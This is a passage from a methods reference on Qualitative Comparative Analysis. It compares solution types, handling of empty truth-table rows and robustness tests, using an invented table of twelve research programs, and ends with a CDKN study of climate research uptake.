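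Rubinson and colleagues warn that cases without the outcome are often so varied that a separate analysis of them gives unclear or inconsistent results. When this happens, they consider it acceptable to explain only the successes and leave the failures to further research.

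## Combinations that no program has tried

The conservative solution for the invented table, L\*M\*~R + E\*~L\*R, does not use the eight remainders. To simplify it further, a researcher has to assume what developers would have done with programs in those empty rows.

### Two ways to fill the empty rows

If the researcher lets the software treat any remainder as a success whenever that shortens the formula, the result is the parsimonious solution:

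L\*M + R → adoption

Read literally, this means that an outside requirement is enough by itself. But the table has no required program from an outside team.

For the intermediate solution, the researcher first states whether each condition should help when it is present or when it is absent. Suppose the researcher expects E, L, M and R all to help when present. These directional expectations determine what the researcher can remove from the conservative paths:

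1. In L\*M\*~R, the researcher removes ~R, because a requirement shouldn't make adoption less likely. L and M stay because they are also in the parsimonious path L\*M.
2. In E\*~L\*R, the researcher removes ~L, because low cost shouldn't hurt. R stays because it is a parsimonious path, and E stays because an embedded team should help.

The result is the true rule:

L\*M + E\*R → adoption

The table shows which remainders each formula counts as successes.

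| E | L | M | R | Intermediate | Parsimonious | Adopted under the true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | | No |

The parsimonious solution gets three rows wrong, all of them for required programs from outside teams.

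The intermediate solution is correct here only because the researcher's expectations are correct. If the researcher had expected independent teams to do better, perhaps because regulators trust them more, they could also drop E from the second path, and the intermediate solution would be L\*M + R too. With no expectation about E, E would stay in that path. The expectation about M makes no difference, because neither conservative path contains ~M.

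### Easy and difficult counterfactuals

An assumption about a remainder is a counterfactual, a claim about a case that does not exist. Ragin and Sonnett (2004) point out in *Between Complexity and Parsimony* that researchers who compare a few cases have long relied on such claims. The sociologist Barrington Moore, for example, asked readers to imagine a United States in which the South had won the Civil War.

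An easy counterfactual adds a helpful condition to a combination that already succeeds. Program 4 was cheap, had a measured benefit and succeeded without a requirement, so it would presumably have succeeded with one. A difficult counterfactual removes a helpful condition. Program 6 was expensive and unmeasured, and it succeeded with an embedded team and a requirement. Assuming it would have succeeded without the team needs a separate argument. Ragin and Sonnett see the difference as one of degree and allow difficult counterfactuals, but they want researchers to defend them. The parsimonious solution includes both kinds without checking either.

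Their own illustration has the same structure as the problem with E and R. Six hypothetical countries have strong left-wing parties, strong unions and a generous welfare state. Eight countries with only strong unions and five with neither have no generous welfare state. No country has strong left-wing parties without strong unions. Strong left-wing parties therefore predict generous welfare perfectly, but so does the combination of strong left-wing parties and strong unions. Choosing between the two explanations depends entirely on whether a country with strong left-wing parties but without strong unions would have a generous welfare state.

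### Ten attempts at shaming

Olav Stokke's study of fisheries agreements shows how much the choice can matter with real data. The ten attempts at shaming concerned cod in the Barents Sea and the Northwest Atlantic, and krill in the Southern Ocean. The five conditions were:

- A: the agreement's scientific advisers supported the criticism.
- C: the target had violated an explicit commitment.
- S: the target needed future deals under the agreement.
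- I: the change was inconvenient to the target.
- D: ignoring the criticism would be politically costly at home. (Stokke's letter for this is R.)

The table, from Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, shows all eight filled rows.

| A | C | S | I | D | Attempts | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
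| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The three solutions rely on the 24 remainders to very different degrees.

| Solution | Formula for success | Remainders counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | A\*S\*I\*D + A\*C\*S\*~I\*~D + A\*~C\*~S\*~I\*~D | 0 |
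| Intermediate | A\*~I + A\*S\*D | 6 |
| Parsimonious | ~I + S\*D | 16 |

To reach the intermediate solution, Ragin and Sonnett remove I from the first conservative path, because inconvenience doesn't encourage a target to change. They remove ~D from the second path and ~C, ~S and ~D from the third for similar reasons. That leaves A\*S\*D, A\*C\*S\*~I and A\*~I. Every case of A\*C\*S\*~I is also a case of A\*~I, so the longer path is redundant.

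The parsimonious solution omits scientific support, although all five successes had it. For a campaign group without such support, this is the most important difference between the formulas. According to the parsimonious solution, the group will succeed if the change is convenient to the target, but the intermediate solution doesn't predict this. The data can't show whether such a group would succeed, because only two attempts lacked scientific support, and both demanded an inconvenient change. Ten of the 16 remainders used to derive the parsimonious solution also lack scientific support.

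A second parsimonious formula, ~I + C\*D + ~C\*S, fits all ten attempts equally well. Cooper and Glaesser note that the usual software reports the formula with the fewest paths, so it omits this one. But under this formula, political costs at home matter only if the target has broken a commitment, and the need for future deals matters only if it hasn't.

### Rules against bad assumptions

Schneider and Wagemann's "enhanced standard analysis" bans three kinds of assumption. A researcher may not assume an outcome for an impossible case, such as a pregnant man. The same remainder may not count as a success in one analysis and a failure in another. No remainder may count as a success if it lacks a condition found to be necessary for success.

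The second rule addresses a real problem, which also arises in the invented table. Three formulas for failure are equally short:

- ~L\*~R + ~E\*~M
- ~L\*~R + L\*~M
- ~L\*~R + ~M\*~R

The first formula assumes that programs from outside teams fail if they are required but unmeasured, while L\*M + R assumes that they succeed. A researcher who published both formulas would be making contradictory assumptions about a combination that no program has tried.

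The third rule would add scientific support back to Stokke's parsimonious solution, making it A\*~I + A\*S\*D. But Cooper, Glaesser and Thomson (2014) show in *Schneider and Wagemann's proposed Enhanced Standard Analysis for Ragin's Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that the rule contradicts itself. All successes had scientific support, so attempts without it must fail. But all failures involved an inconvenient change, so by the same logic attempts that demand a convenient change must succeed. Eight remainders lack scientific support and demand a convenient change, so they would have to both fail and succeed.

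Cooper and Glaesser later softened this objection after a reviewer pointed out that there is no contradiction if those eight combinations can't exist. But then applying the rule means assuming they are impossible without having asked a fisheries expert. Cooper and colleagues trace the problem to the evidence for necessity. A new case in an empty row can refute a statement of necessity, but not a statement of sufficiency based on the filled rows. Only one of the 16 possible rows without scientific support contains any attempts.

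In the invented table, the absence of a requirement passed the necessity test for failure, so this rule would forbid a researcher to count any required program as a failure. It would therefore repeat the parsimonious solution's mistake of treating R alone as sufficient for adoption, even though six of the eight rows with a requirement are empty.

### Causes or recipes

Baumgartner and Thiem accept only the parsimonious solution as a description of causes. Their argument builds on Mackie's idea that every part of a cause must be indispensable. In the invented table, programs 4 and 9 differ only in low cost, programs 4 and 12 only in measured benefit, and programs 5 and 11 only in the requirement. The two programs in each pair have different outcomes, which is evidence that L, M and R all matter. Wherever two programs differ only in whether the team is embedded or outside (E), both succeed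 or both fail. So by including E in E\*R, the researcher makes a claim that the comparisons do not support.

On this view, L\*M + R isn't wrong. Baumgartner and Ambühl explain in *cna* that a condition's absence from a formula means only that the data contain no evidence for its relevance, not that the condition is irrelevant. L\*M + R therefore means that L and M work together and that R works on a different route. Both are true under L\*M + E\*R, so the shorter formula describes the same causes in less detail.

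But a funder who treats L\*M + R as a recipe might pay for a campaign to require an outside team's expensive technique. Under the true rule, the developer would not adopt the technique even if it were required.

Ragin, Schneider and others want formulas whose assumptions are plausible given what researchers know about the cases. Krupnik and Koniewski (2022), in *Choosing a qualitative comparative analysis solution in multi-method impact evaluation*, report Schneider's objection that real data rarely meet the requirements for reading causes directly from a formula. One assumption that guarantees a correct reading is that unmeasured causes of the outcome stay constant across the cases, unless they work through the measured conditions. Baumgartner and Ambühl, in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*, concede that this assumption is strong and hard to justify in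 observational studies. It is unlikely to hold for twelve research programs that approached different developers. But unmeasured causes can also mislead a researcher who uses the intermediate solution, so they are a weak reason to prefer it.

### Baumgartner's simulations

Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, criticizes defenders of the intermediate solution for never clearly defining what it is supposed to find. One proposal was that it finds combinations that guarantee the outcome, but no handful of conditions can guarantee anything in the social world. For example, all the known causes of economic growth were in place in January 2020, but the pandemic stopped them from producing growth.

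Baumgartner therefore proposes a weaker standard. A combination is robustly sufficient if the outcome always follows when all the necessary background conditions are present and no unmeasured cause can produce the outcome independently. It is minimally robustly sufficient if no part of it would be enough on its own.

To test the solutions against both standards, Baumgartner generated 1,000 random causal structures, each with one outcome and five possible causes, some of them irrelevant. For each structure, Baumgartner removed 2, 9 or 16 of the 32 possible combinations, then added copies of the remaining cases to vary the sample size. In some data sets, 5% or 15% of the cases were replaced with ones that contradicted the true structure. Fuzzy versions brought the total to 15,000 data sets. Baumgartner then ran QCA on each data set at three consistency thresholds. One version of the intermediate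 solution used entirely correct directional expectations, and another assumed that every condition helps.

The best choice depended on the standard. With crisp data, 83% of the conservative solution's paths were robustly sufficient, compared with 63% for the parsimonious solution. Unsimplified truth table rows did better, at 88%, but they always contained unnecessary conditions. The parsimonious solution was best at finding minimal recipes. In crisp data without errors, 75% of its paths were minimal recipes, compared with 60% for the intermediate solution with correct expectations and 28% for the conservative solution. With errors in the data, the parsimonious solution's share fell to 20%, which was still the highest.

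The intermediate solution did not come first on either standard. Baumgartner recommends the conservative solution or the unsimplified rows for finding combinations that work, but would still use the parsimonious solution to identify causes. The parsimonious solution's success rate at finding minimal recipes was too low to recommend it for that task unless the data are very clean.

The invented table gives the opposite ranking. Both intermediate paths are minimal recipes. Both conservative paths work but contain an unnecessary condition, and one of the two parsimonious paths, R, doesn't work. One table can't overturn an average over thousands of simulated data sets, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to any particular study. The simulated data sets had at least 26 cases, more than twice as many as a study of a dozen programs. Baumgartner acknowledges that the simulated errors were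 random, whereas real errors may be biased, and that the intermediate solution might do better in some settings.

### Building formulas from single conditions

Baumgartner introduced coincidence analysis in 2009. The current version, by Baumgartner and Ambühl, avoids remainders by starting with single conditions and adding more only as needed, whereas QCA starts with complete combinations and removes conditions.

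With no exceptions allowed, the method would analyze the twelve invented programs as follows:

1. It tests each condition, present and absent. Only R passes, because developers adopted both required programs.
2. It tests pairs that don't contain R. E\*L, L\*M and E\*~M pass. Longer combinations add nothing new.
3. It looks for the shortest lists of these four that cover all six successes. Only L\*M + R does.

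Coincidence analysis never assigns an outcome to an empty row, but it still returns the parsimonious solution. R passes the first test because no required program failed, but none of the required programs came from an outside team. The method therefore avoids explicit assumptions about the missing programs, but a funder who treats R as a recipe for success is still assuming that a required program from an outside team would succeed.

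Coincidence analysis also aims to report every formula that fits equally well, so it would list both parsimonious formulas for Stokke's data. It can analyze chains of causes too. For example, embedded teams might be more likely to measure a benefit, and measuring a benefit might then lead to adoption.

With so few cases, however, the result is sensitive to the thresholds. QCA applies its consistency threshold to the rows of the truth table. Each row in the invented table is entirely successful or entirely unsuccessful, so lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.8 changes nothing. Coincidence analysis applies its thresholds to the conditions and formulas. If the researcher lowers both consistency and coverage to 0.8, E passes by itself, with five of six on each measure, and L + R passes with one exception. The method then returns E and L + R as rival formulas, neither of which includes measured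 benefit, although it is part of the true rule.

### Choosing and reporting a solution

Krupnik and Koniewski suggest that evaluators ask themselves three questions:

1. Does the user of the results expect a single type of solution?
2. Is it worse to include an irrelevant condition or to omit one that matters?
3. Will the causal claims rest only on regular patterns across cases?

They recommend treating the parsimonious solution as the only valid one if the user wants one type of solution, is mainly worried about irrelevant conditions, and will use no other evidence to support the claims. They expect this to be rare in evaluations. For evaluators who also plan to use the histories of individual cases, they recommend the more flexible approach, usually a conservative or intermediate solution.

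The second question matters to a funder. If E is irrelevant but stays in the formula, the funder may waste money placing a team inside a developer. If E matters but is missing, the funder may support a campaign for a requirement that doesn't lead to adoption. Which mistake is worse depends on the costs, which the researcher may not know. Krupnik and Koniewski therefore advise reporting all the solutions, whichever one the researcher prefers.

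With a dozen programs, the researcher should also turn each assumption into a question that someone who knows the developers could answer. The invented table needs six:

| Would developers adopt... | Needed for |
| --- | --- |
| a required, cheap, measured technique from an outside team? | Both simpler solutions |
| a required, cheap, unmeasured technique from an embedded team? | Both simpler solutions |
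| a required, cheap, measured technique from an embedded team? | Both simpler solutions |
| a required, expensive, unmeasured technique from an outside team? | Parsimonious only |
| a required, expensive, measured technique from an outside team? | Parsimonious only |
| a required, cheap, unmeasured technique from an outside team? | Parsimonious only |

The experts should answer before they see the formulas, and give reasons. If they can't answer the last three questions, the researcher should leave both simpler solutions in the report and say that the data can't show whether a required technique also needs an embedded team.

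A real program would be better evidence than an expert's guess. If the researcher found just one program that was required, expensive and from an outside team, and that developers had rejected, R would no longer be sufficient by itself. The software's parsimonious solution would then be L\*M + E\*R, the same as the intermediate one.

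## Testing the result against chance and coding errors

For the twelve invented programs, the intermediate solution, L\*M + E\*R, is the true rule, and the parsimonious solution, L\*M + R, differs from it only by leaving out the embedded team. A researcher studying real programs has no true rule to compare with, but can still test whether a formula stays the same after small changes to the data and how often random outcomes would produce an equally tidy formula.

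The figures for the invented table below were calculated for this reference. As before, the intermediate solutions assume that each of the four conditions helps when present.

### Leaving out one program at a time

A leave-one-out test repeats the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different program each time. Leaving out any one of seven programs changes nothing, because another program is in the same truth table row. The other five each have a row to themselves, and leaving out any one of them changes at least one formula.

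| Program left out | Parsimonious solution | Intermediate solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | L\*M + R | L\*M + E\*R |
| 4 | L\*M + R, or E\*L + R | E\*L\*M + E\*R |
| 5 | L\*M + R, or L\*M + E\*~M | L\*M + E\*R, or L\*M + E\*~M\*R |
| 6 | L\*M + R | L\*M + E\*M\*R |
| 11 | L\*M + R, or L\*M + E | L\*M + E\*R |
| 12 | L + R | L\*M + E\*R |

Program 4, in row 0110, is the only success with an outside team. Without it, two parsimonious formulas fit equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether a low-cost technique needs a measured benefit or an embedded team. The intermediate solution then includes an embedded team (E) in both paths, and a funder would conclude that outside teams never succeed. Leaving out program 6 instead puts measured benefit in both paths, so a funder would conclude that programs without one never succeed. Without program 12, the parsimonious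 solution treats low cost as sufficient by itself.

If only one program provides evidence that outside teams can succeed, the conclusion should depend on that program, so this dependence isn't a mistake in the method. The researcher can use the test to see which histories to check most carefully.

Hug's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013) ran the same test on a study of 16 rich democracies. The original analysis found two paths to a generous welfare state. Both included strong unions and a corporatist industrial system, in which organized employers and workers help set economic policy. One added a strong left-wing party and the other added sociocultural homogeneity. Leaving out Ireland or Belgium removed one of the paths, and leaving out any other country changed nothing. When Hug left out two countries at a time, the formula changed for 29 of the 120 pairs, or 24%.

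### Recoding one score at a time

Now suppose a coder records program 4 as a failure, perhaps because the developer uses the technique without saying so. The intermediate solution again becomes E\*L\*M + E\*R. All five remaining successes have embedded teams, so E passes the necessity test with a perfect score. The parsimonious solution becomes E\*L + R. When program 4 was missing, L\*M + R was one of two candidates, but it no longer fits the data.

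The intermediate solution is more sensitive to miscoded outcomes than to missing programs. Recoding the twelve outcomes one at a time changes it eight times, while leaving out programs one at a time changes it three times.

Checking for contradictory rows would miss most single coding errors. The table has 60 entries (48 for conditions and 12 for outcomes), and changing a single entry creates a contradictory row for only 18 of them. For example, if a coder records program 1 as a failure, its row becomes contradictory, because programs 2 and 3 have the same conditions and succeeded.

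In Hug's data, recoding the outcome of one country at a time changed the formula for four of the 16 countries. Two of these recodings removed a path, and the other two added one, such as a path in which strong unions produced a generous welfare state only when the other three conditions were absent.

Hug writes that recoding two outcomes changed the formula more than 60% of the time, but the accompanying table lists the original formula for only 21 of the 120 pairs. The count depends on whether a row with five countries still passes when one of them is recoded, which lowers the row's consistency to 0.8. It passes at a threshold of 0.75, and Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa, in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016), calculate that 64 of the 120 pairs then change the formula. If the row must be perfectly consistent, 99 pairs change it, as do nine of the 16 single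 recodings, according to a count made for this reference.

Thiem and colleagues also found that Hug had accidentally miscoded the outcomes of Germany and the Netherlands. With the correct scores, the two countries would share a contradictory row with Switzerland.

A researcher seldom knows how many errors a table contains. Thiem and colleagues therefore prefer to give each outcome the same independent chance of being wrong. The conservative solution of the invented table survives only if the outcomes of programs 1 to 6, 11 and 12 are all right. Programs 7 to 10 fill two rows, with two programs in each, and errors in a row change the solution only if both of its outcomes are wrong. With a 5% chance of error per outcome, the solution survives 66% of the time, and with a 10% chance, 42%.

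Such error rates are realistic. Hug cites a survey in which about 10% of respondents misreported whether they had changed jobs, and estimated error rates of up to 20% for the outcomes in studies of civil war and social protest.

### Moving the thresholds

Changing the cutoff for low cost can reclassify several programs at once. *ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents an R package, ThSQCA, that repeats a crisp-set analysis over a range of cutoffs. The package can vary the cutoff for the outcome, one condition, several conditions together, or conditions and the outcome at the same time.

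Suppose that "low cost" in the invented table meant adding at most 10% to the developer's computing bill. Program 4 adds 8%, program 11 adds 12%, and no other program is near the limit. A sweep then gives these results:

| Limit for low cost | What changes | Intermediate solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 8% | Program 4 joins 9 and 10, which failed | E\*L\*M + E\*R |
| 8% to just under 12% | Nothing | L\*M + E\*R |
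| 12% or more, with a consistency threshold of 0.75 | Program 11 joins 1, 2 and 3, which succeeded | L\*M + E\*R |
| 12% or more, with a consistency threshold of 0.8 | The same | ~E\*L\*M + E\*R, or ~E\*L\*M + E\*~L\*R |

In the last two lines, three of the four programs in the mixed row succeeded, so its consistency is exactly 0.75. If the threshold is 0.8, the row counts as a failure and the first path requires an outside team, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion at the top of the table. Neither 0.75 nor 0.8 is better justified as a threshold here.

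Oana and Schneider (2021), in *A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA*, call the interval in which a solution stays the same its sensitivity range. Their protocol also compares the preferred solution with plausible alternatives. The part common to all of them is the robust core. A case is "shaky" if the preferred solution covers it but the alternatives don't, and "possible" if only the alternatives cover it. The same comparison can be made among the intermediate solutions in the leave-one-out table. Only programs 1, 2 and 3 are on a path in every solution, so the other three of the six successes are shaky.

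Toyoda does not present ThSQCA as a test of robustness. A researcher may want different cutoffs because each defines a different outcome, such as use in one released model or use in all of them. Toyoda often finds fewer and longer paths as the cutoff for the outcome rises. With only six successes, a stricter definition of adoption could leave too few to compare.

Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, replicated three published fuzzy-set studies and concluded that minor changes to thresholds and conditions could alter the findings. Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, objects that they exaggerated the problem. Krogslund and colleagues sampled 3,000 pairs of minimum and maximum consistency thresholds for each study, but the maximum has no effect on the solution, and no careful researcher would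 set the minimum below 0.75. With a minimum of 0.75 or higher, the results were more stable than they reported.

That objection is a good one for consistency thresholds, but it doesn't resolve the calibration problem, since moving just one program across the limit for low cost changed the solution.

Krogslund and colleagues also found that QCA returned combinations containing randomly generated variables. This can easily happen with twelve programs. A condition decided by coin flips can replace measured benefit (M) in L\*M + R if programs 1 to 4 all have it and program 12 doesn't, or the reverse. The chance of that is 1 in 16. With ten such conditions, the chance that at least one fits as well as M is 48%.

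### Shuffling the outcomes

A researcher can test the whole table against chance by keeping the programs in their rows and distributing the six successes among them at random. There are 924 ways to do this, and 40 of them (4.3%) leave no contradictory row. By the usual 5% convention, the table's lack of contradictions is unlikely to be luck.

That conclusion holds only if the researcher chose the four conditions in advance. Choosing four from eight candidates gives 70 chances to find a clean table. If every set of four spread the programs over rows in the same way, shuffled outcomes would produce about three clean tables on average. A fair test would repeat the entire search after each shuffle and count how often the search finds at least one clean table.

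The same shuffles can test a single path. Four programs are on L\*M, and all four succeed in 28 of the 924 arrangements, or 3%. Only two are on E\*R, and both succeed in 210 arrangements, or 23%. If a path had three programs, all three would succeed in 9% of arrangements. With six successes among twelve programs, a path therefore needs at least four programs to pass a 5% test, even if all of them succeed.

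E\*R fails this test although it is part of the true rule. PoliSciData's *QCA's Blind Spot* describes this as a problem of low statistical power, which can lead researchers to discard true paths. When a path fails the test on so few programs, researchers can conclude only that they can't distinguish it from chance.

A result can still pass the test by chance because QCA tests many hypotheses at once, as Braumoeller (2015) points out in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*. Four conditions can form 80 different combinations if each may be present, absent or left out. A researcher who had predicted L\*M could use the 3% as it stands, but one who found it by searching would need to correct for the number of tests. Braumoeller's software, *QCAfalsePositive*, makes this correction.

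Hug reaches a similar limit with a different argument. Two earlier statistical approaches require at least six or seven supporting cases before accepting a necessary condition. Hug applies the same minimum to each path, so a formula with three paths would need at least 18 cases. The invented study has six successes, so it could support at most one path.

Gibson and Vann's bootstrapped assessment measures how often QCA returns any formula from random data. The researcher generates 2,000 random data sets and runs QCA on them with the same thresholds used for the real data. Each set has the same number of cases and conditions as the real one, and each condition and the outcome are as common as in the real one. In Gibson and Vann's test on a study of rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative movement, in Florida's 67 counties, about 94% of the random data sets produced a formula. Requiring at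 least three counties per row and a consistency of 0.9 cut this to about 6%. These stricter thresholds also reduced the formula for the real data from three paths, which covered 47% of the counties with rallies, to one path, which covered 32%.

A version of this test that keeps the programs in their rows gives a worse result for the invented table. QCA returns a formula for all 924 arrangements, because each contains at least one row in which every program succeeded. Requiring at least two programs per row lowers that share to 50%. Requiring at least three lowers it to 9%, but leaves only the row for programs 1, 2 and 3.

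Shuffling also helps when outcomes are lopsided. Suppose developers adopted ten of twelve programs, and a path contains nine of the ten successes and one of the two failures. Its consistency is 0.9, which looks strong, but the path excludes only half of the failures. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, recommends also reporting the share of failures a path excludes, because consistency ignores every case outside the path. In De Souter's simulations, this measure and a similar one for necessity helped identify correct formulas.

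### Simulations in which the truth is known

Shuffling shows what QCA does when there is no pattern. Researchers test how it performs when there is one by generating data from a known rule and checking whether QCA recovers the rule.

Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, generated hundreds of thousands of data sets, each with between 20 and 300 cases, from a rule with four conditions. In some data sets, every combination of conditions was equally likely, while in others some combinations were more common, as in most real data. Each data set also had up to three cases that contradicted the rule. Arel-Bundock compared the parsimonious solutions with the rule, using consistency thresholds of 1 and 0.75.

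To count the false claims in a formula, Arel-Bundock lists every simpler formula that can be made by deleting some of its parts. These simpler formulas and the formula itself are called submodels. A submodel is true if it can also be made by deleting parts of the true rule. The measure of error, "wrongness", is the share of submodels that are false.

For example, E\*L + R, the parsimonious solution after recoding program 4, has seven submodels. Compared with the true rule L\*M + E\*R, four are true: E, L, R and L + R. The other three are false:

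- E\*L, because embedding and low cost belong to different paths.
- E + R, because embedding and a requirement belong to the same path.
- E\*L + R, which combines both mistakes.

Its wrongness is therefore 3/7, or 43%. The original parsimonious solution, L\*M + R, also has seven submodels, but all are true, so its wrongness is 0.

In Arel-Bundock's simulations, about 30% of the claims were false with one bad case in 50, and about 60% with three. At a threshold of 1, adding good cases didn't help. A single bad case among 300 still made about 38% of the claims false, and three made more than 70% false. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 helped considerably in large data sets, where one exception barely affects a row with many cases. It helped little in the smallest data sets, where 20 good cases and one bad one still led to about 30% false claims, and three bad ones to about 60%.

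All of these simulations used more cases than the twelve programs compared here. In the invented table, lowering the consistency threshold from 1 to 0.75 does not protect against a single wrong outcome. Even in the largest row, which has three programs, one error reduces consistency to 0.67, below both thresholds.

Arel-Bundock also measured completeness, the share of the rule's submodels that the solution recovers. For example, the solution L\*M + R recovers seven of the 15 submodels of the rule L\*M + E\*R. Recovering the full rule usually took more than 70 cases, and typically more than 300 when some combinations were much more common than others.

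These scores depend on how one counts mistakes. Baumgartner and Falk (2024), in *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*, show that wrongness counts the same mistake several times. They compare three formulas that make the same error but contain increasing amounts of true detail. The share of true submodels falls from 86% to 77% as detail is added, even though the detail makes the formula better. The figures of 30% and 60% therefore don't measure the share of separate mistakes in a typical result. This objection doesn't affect the finding that one bad case can make a formula false.

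### Whether incomplete formulas count as correct

Baumgartner and Thiem argue in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* that a QCA formula can be correct without being complete. They agree that testing QCA requires artificial data, but they reject the standard used in many earlier simulations, which counted any formula that differed from the full rule as a failure. They read a list of equally well-fitting formulas as a claim that at least one of them is true.

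Arel-Bundock adopted both rules and scored only the best formula on each list. QCA returned a single formula for 77% of the data sets, but it returned 72 formulas for one of them. If only the best formula counts, leaving out program 4 does no harm, because L\*M + R is still one of the two formulas returned, but recoding program 4 does, because E\*L + R is then the only formula.

Their reply answers the complaint that twelve cases rarely reveal the whole rule, but it doesn't address wrong scores, which can produce false formulas as well as incomplete ones. It also gives little help to a funder choosing between two formulas when one points to measuring benefit and the other to a closer relationship with a developer.

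### Whether knowing the cases solves the problem

Ragin and Wendy Olsen have objected that simulated cases have no histories, whereas a researcher using QCA knows the cases and can correct mistakes. Rohlfing replies that if case studies could identify every irrelevant condition beforehand, researchers wouldn't need the truth table. Researchers who test different thresholds on their own data are also running simulations, so they can't reject simulations in principle.

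Rohlfing also warns against judging QCA by a single artificial data set, which may happen to be favorable or unfavorable. This warning applies to the invented table, which can show how a formula fails but not how often formulas fail.

The argument for relying on case knowledge is strongest in a small study. With twelve programs, a researcher can reread every file, and the leave-one-out test shows that programs 4, 5, 6, 11 and 12 deserve the most attention. An interview might reveal that a developer has been using program 4 all along. But case knowledge doesn't help if the developer keeps that use secret, and it can't fill a truth-table row for a combination of conditions that no program has tried.

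Rutten argues in *Applying and Assessing Large-N QCA* that because QCA is based on cases, it should be sensitive to changes in them, and that researchers have to interpret robustness tests using what they know about the subject. So a changed formula isn't necessarily a bad sign. If program 4 really was an outside team's success, the formula that includes it is better than the one that doesn't. But the claim that outside teams can succeed still rests on one program, however carefully the researcher has studied it.

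### Whether QCA supports causal claims

Rubinson and Ragin go further than most defenders of QCA in writing that "the technique itself is descriptive", although researchers mostly use it to study causes. It shows which combinations of conditions go with an outcome but not why, and researchers can infer causes only at the level of the individual case.

The shuffling test matters much less if the purpose is only to describe the twelve programs, because the six successes followed the pattern whether or not it arose by luck. Coding errors still matter just as much, since wrong scores would make the description inaccurate. If a funder uses the formula to advise a thirteenth team, the possibility of luck matters again because the funder is going beyond description.

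Baumgartner, Thiem and De Souter treat QCA as a method for discovering causes by comparing cases such as programs 4 and 12, which differ only in measured benefit. De Souter explains that the method is guaranteed to produce results compatible with the true causes if the data have no errors and include every possible combination of conditions. The invented table has no errors, but half of its rows are empty. A real table of twelve programs would probably have both errors and empty rows.

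For a study of this size, Rubinson and Ragin's position is easier to defend. The formula can identify pairs of programs worth comparing, but the causal evidence has to come from their histories. If low cost and a measured benefit led to the adoption of program 4, its history should show that the developer's staff knew the measurement before they decided, and ideally that they discussed it. The history of program 12 should show that the staff doubted the technique because it was untested. If they instead rejected it because its author had left the field, the comparison between the two programs no longer supports M.

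### What to report

The software for these tests has improved. CRAN's *qcaERT* (2026), an R package, includes functions for leaving out cases, drawing subsamples and varying calibration and consistency thresholds. With twelve programs, a researcher can report the results in full:

1. **Search:** every condition considered, and how many sets of conditions the researcher tried.
2. **Leave-one-out:** the formulas without each program, and which programs are alone in their rows.
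3. **Recoding:** the formulas after changing each doubtful score, including scores for conditions.
4. **Thresholds:** the range of calibration and consistency thresholds within which the solution stays the same.
5. **Shuffling:** how often random outcomes give a table without contradictory rows, repeating any search for conditions each time.
6. **Alternatives:** all the formulas that fit equally well in each test.
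7. **Histories:** the evidence from individual programs for and against each path.

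## What studies of research and technology projects found

The closest precedent for a QCA of alignment programs is a study of climate research. The Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN), which the British and Dutch governments funded, paid for research meant to change climate policy in developing countries. In *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake*, Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister (2016) asked which combinations of conditions led officials, funders and others to use the results within two years. All three worked for or advised CDKN, and none had used QCA before.

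### Twenty climate research projects

CDKN had about 50 finished projects. The evaluators kept the 20 with complete information, most of which CDKN had commissioned between 2010 and 2012. Policymakers or practitioners had taken up ten of the 20.

One researcher scored every project on a four-point scale (0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1) using written rules, and one or two others checked the scores. The evaluators then converted the scores to yes or no. A project needed at least 0.66 to count as a yes on most conditions, but only 0.33 on the outcome. An outcome score of 0.33 meant that nobody had yet changed a policy but work informed by the research was still under way.

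The evaluators shortlisted 13 conditions that CDKN's staff considered important. The figures below were calculated for this reference from the percentages in the report.

| Condition | Taken up, of projects with it | Taken up, of projects without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible, good-quality research | 10 of 17 | 0 of 3 |
| Communication aimed at policymakers | 9 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Demand from policymakers | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
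| Engagement of policymakers during the project | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Policy-relevant gap in knowledge | 8 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Influence on wider debates | 8 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Local or national scale | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Earlier relationship with policymakers | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Design aligned with CDKN's other work | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
| Implementation aligned with CDKN's other work | 5 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
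| Plans for continuing the work | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Receptive policy environment | 3 of 9 | 7 of 11 |
| Stable country | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The evaluators dropped the last two conditions because they "behaved contrary to logic." Research had done better in unstable countries and unreceptive environments. They also raised the cutoffs for engagement and for continuing the work after seeing early results, because the original ones were too low to be meaningful.

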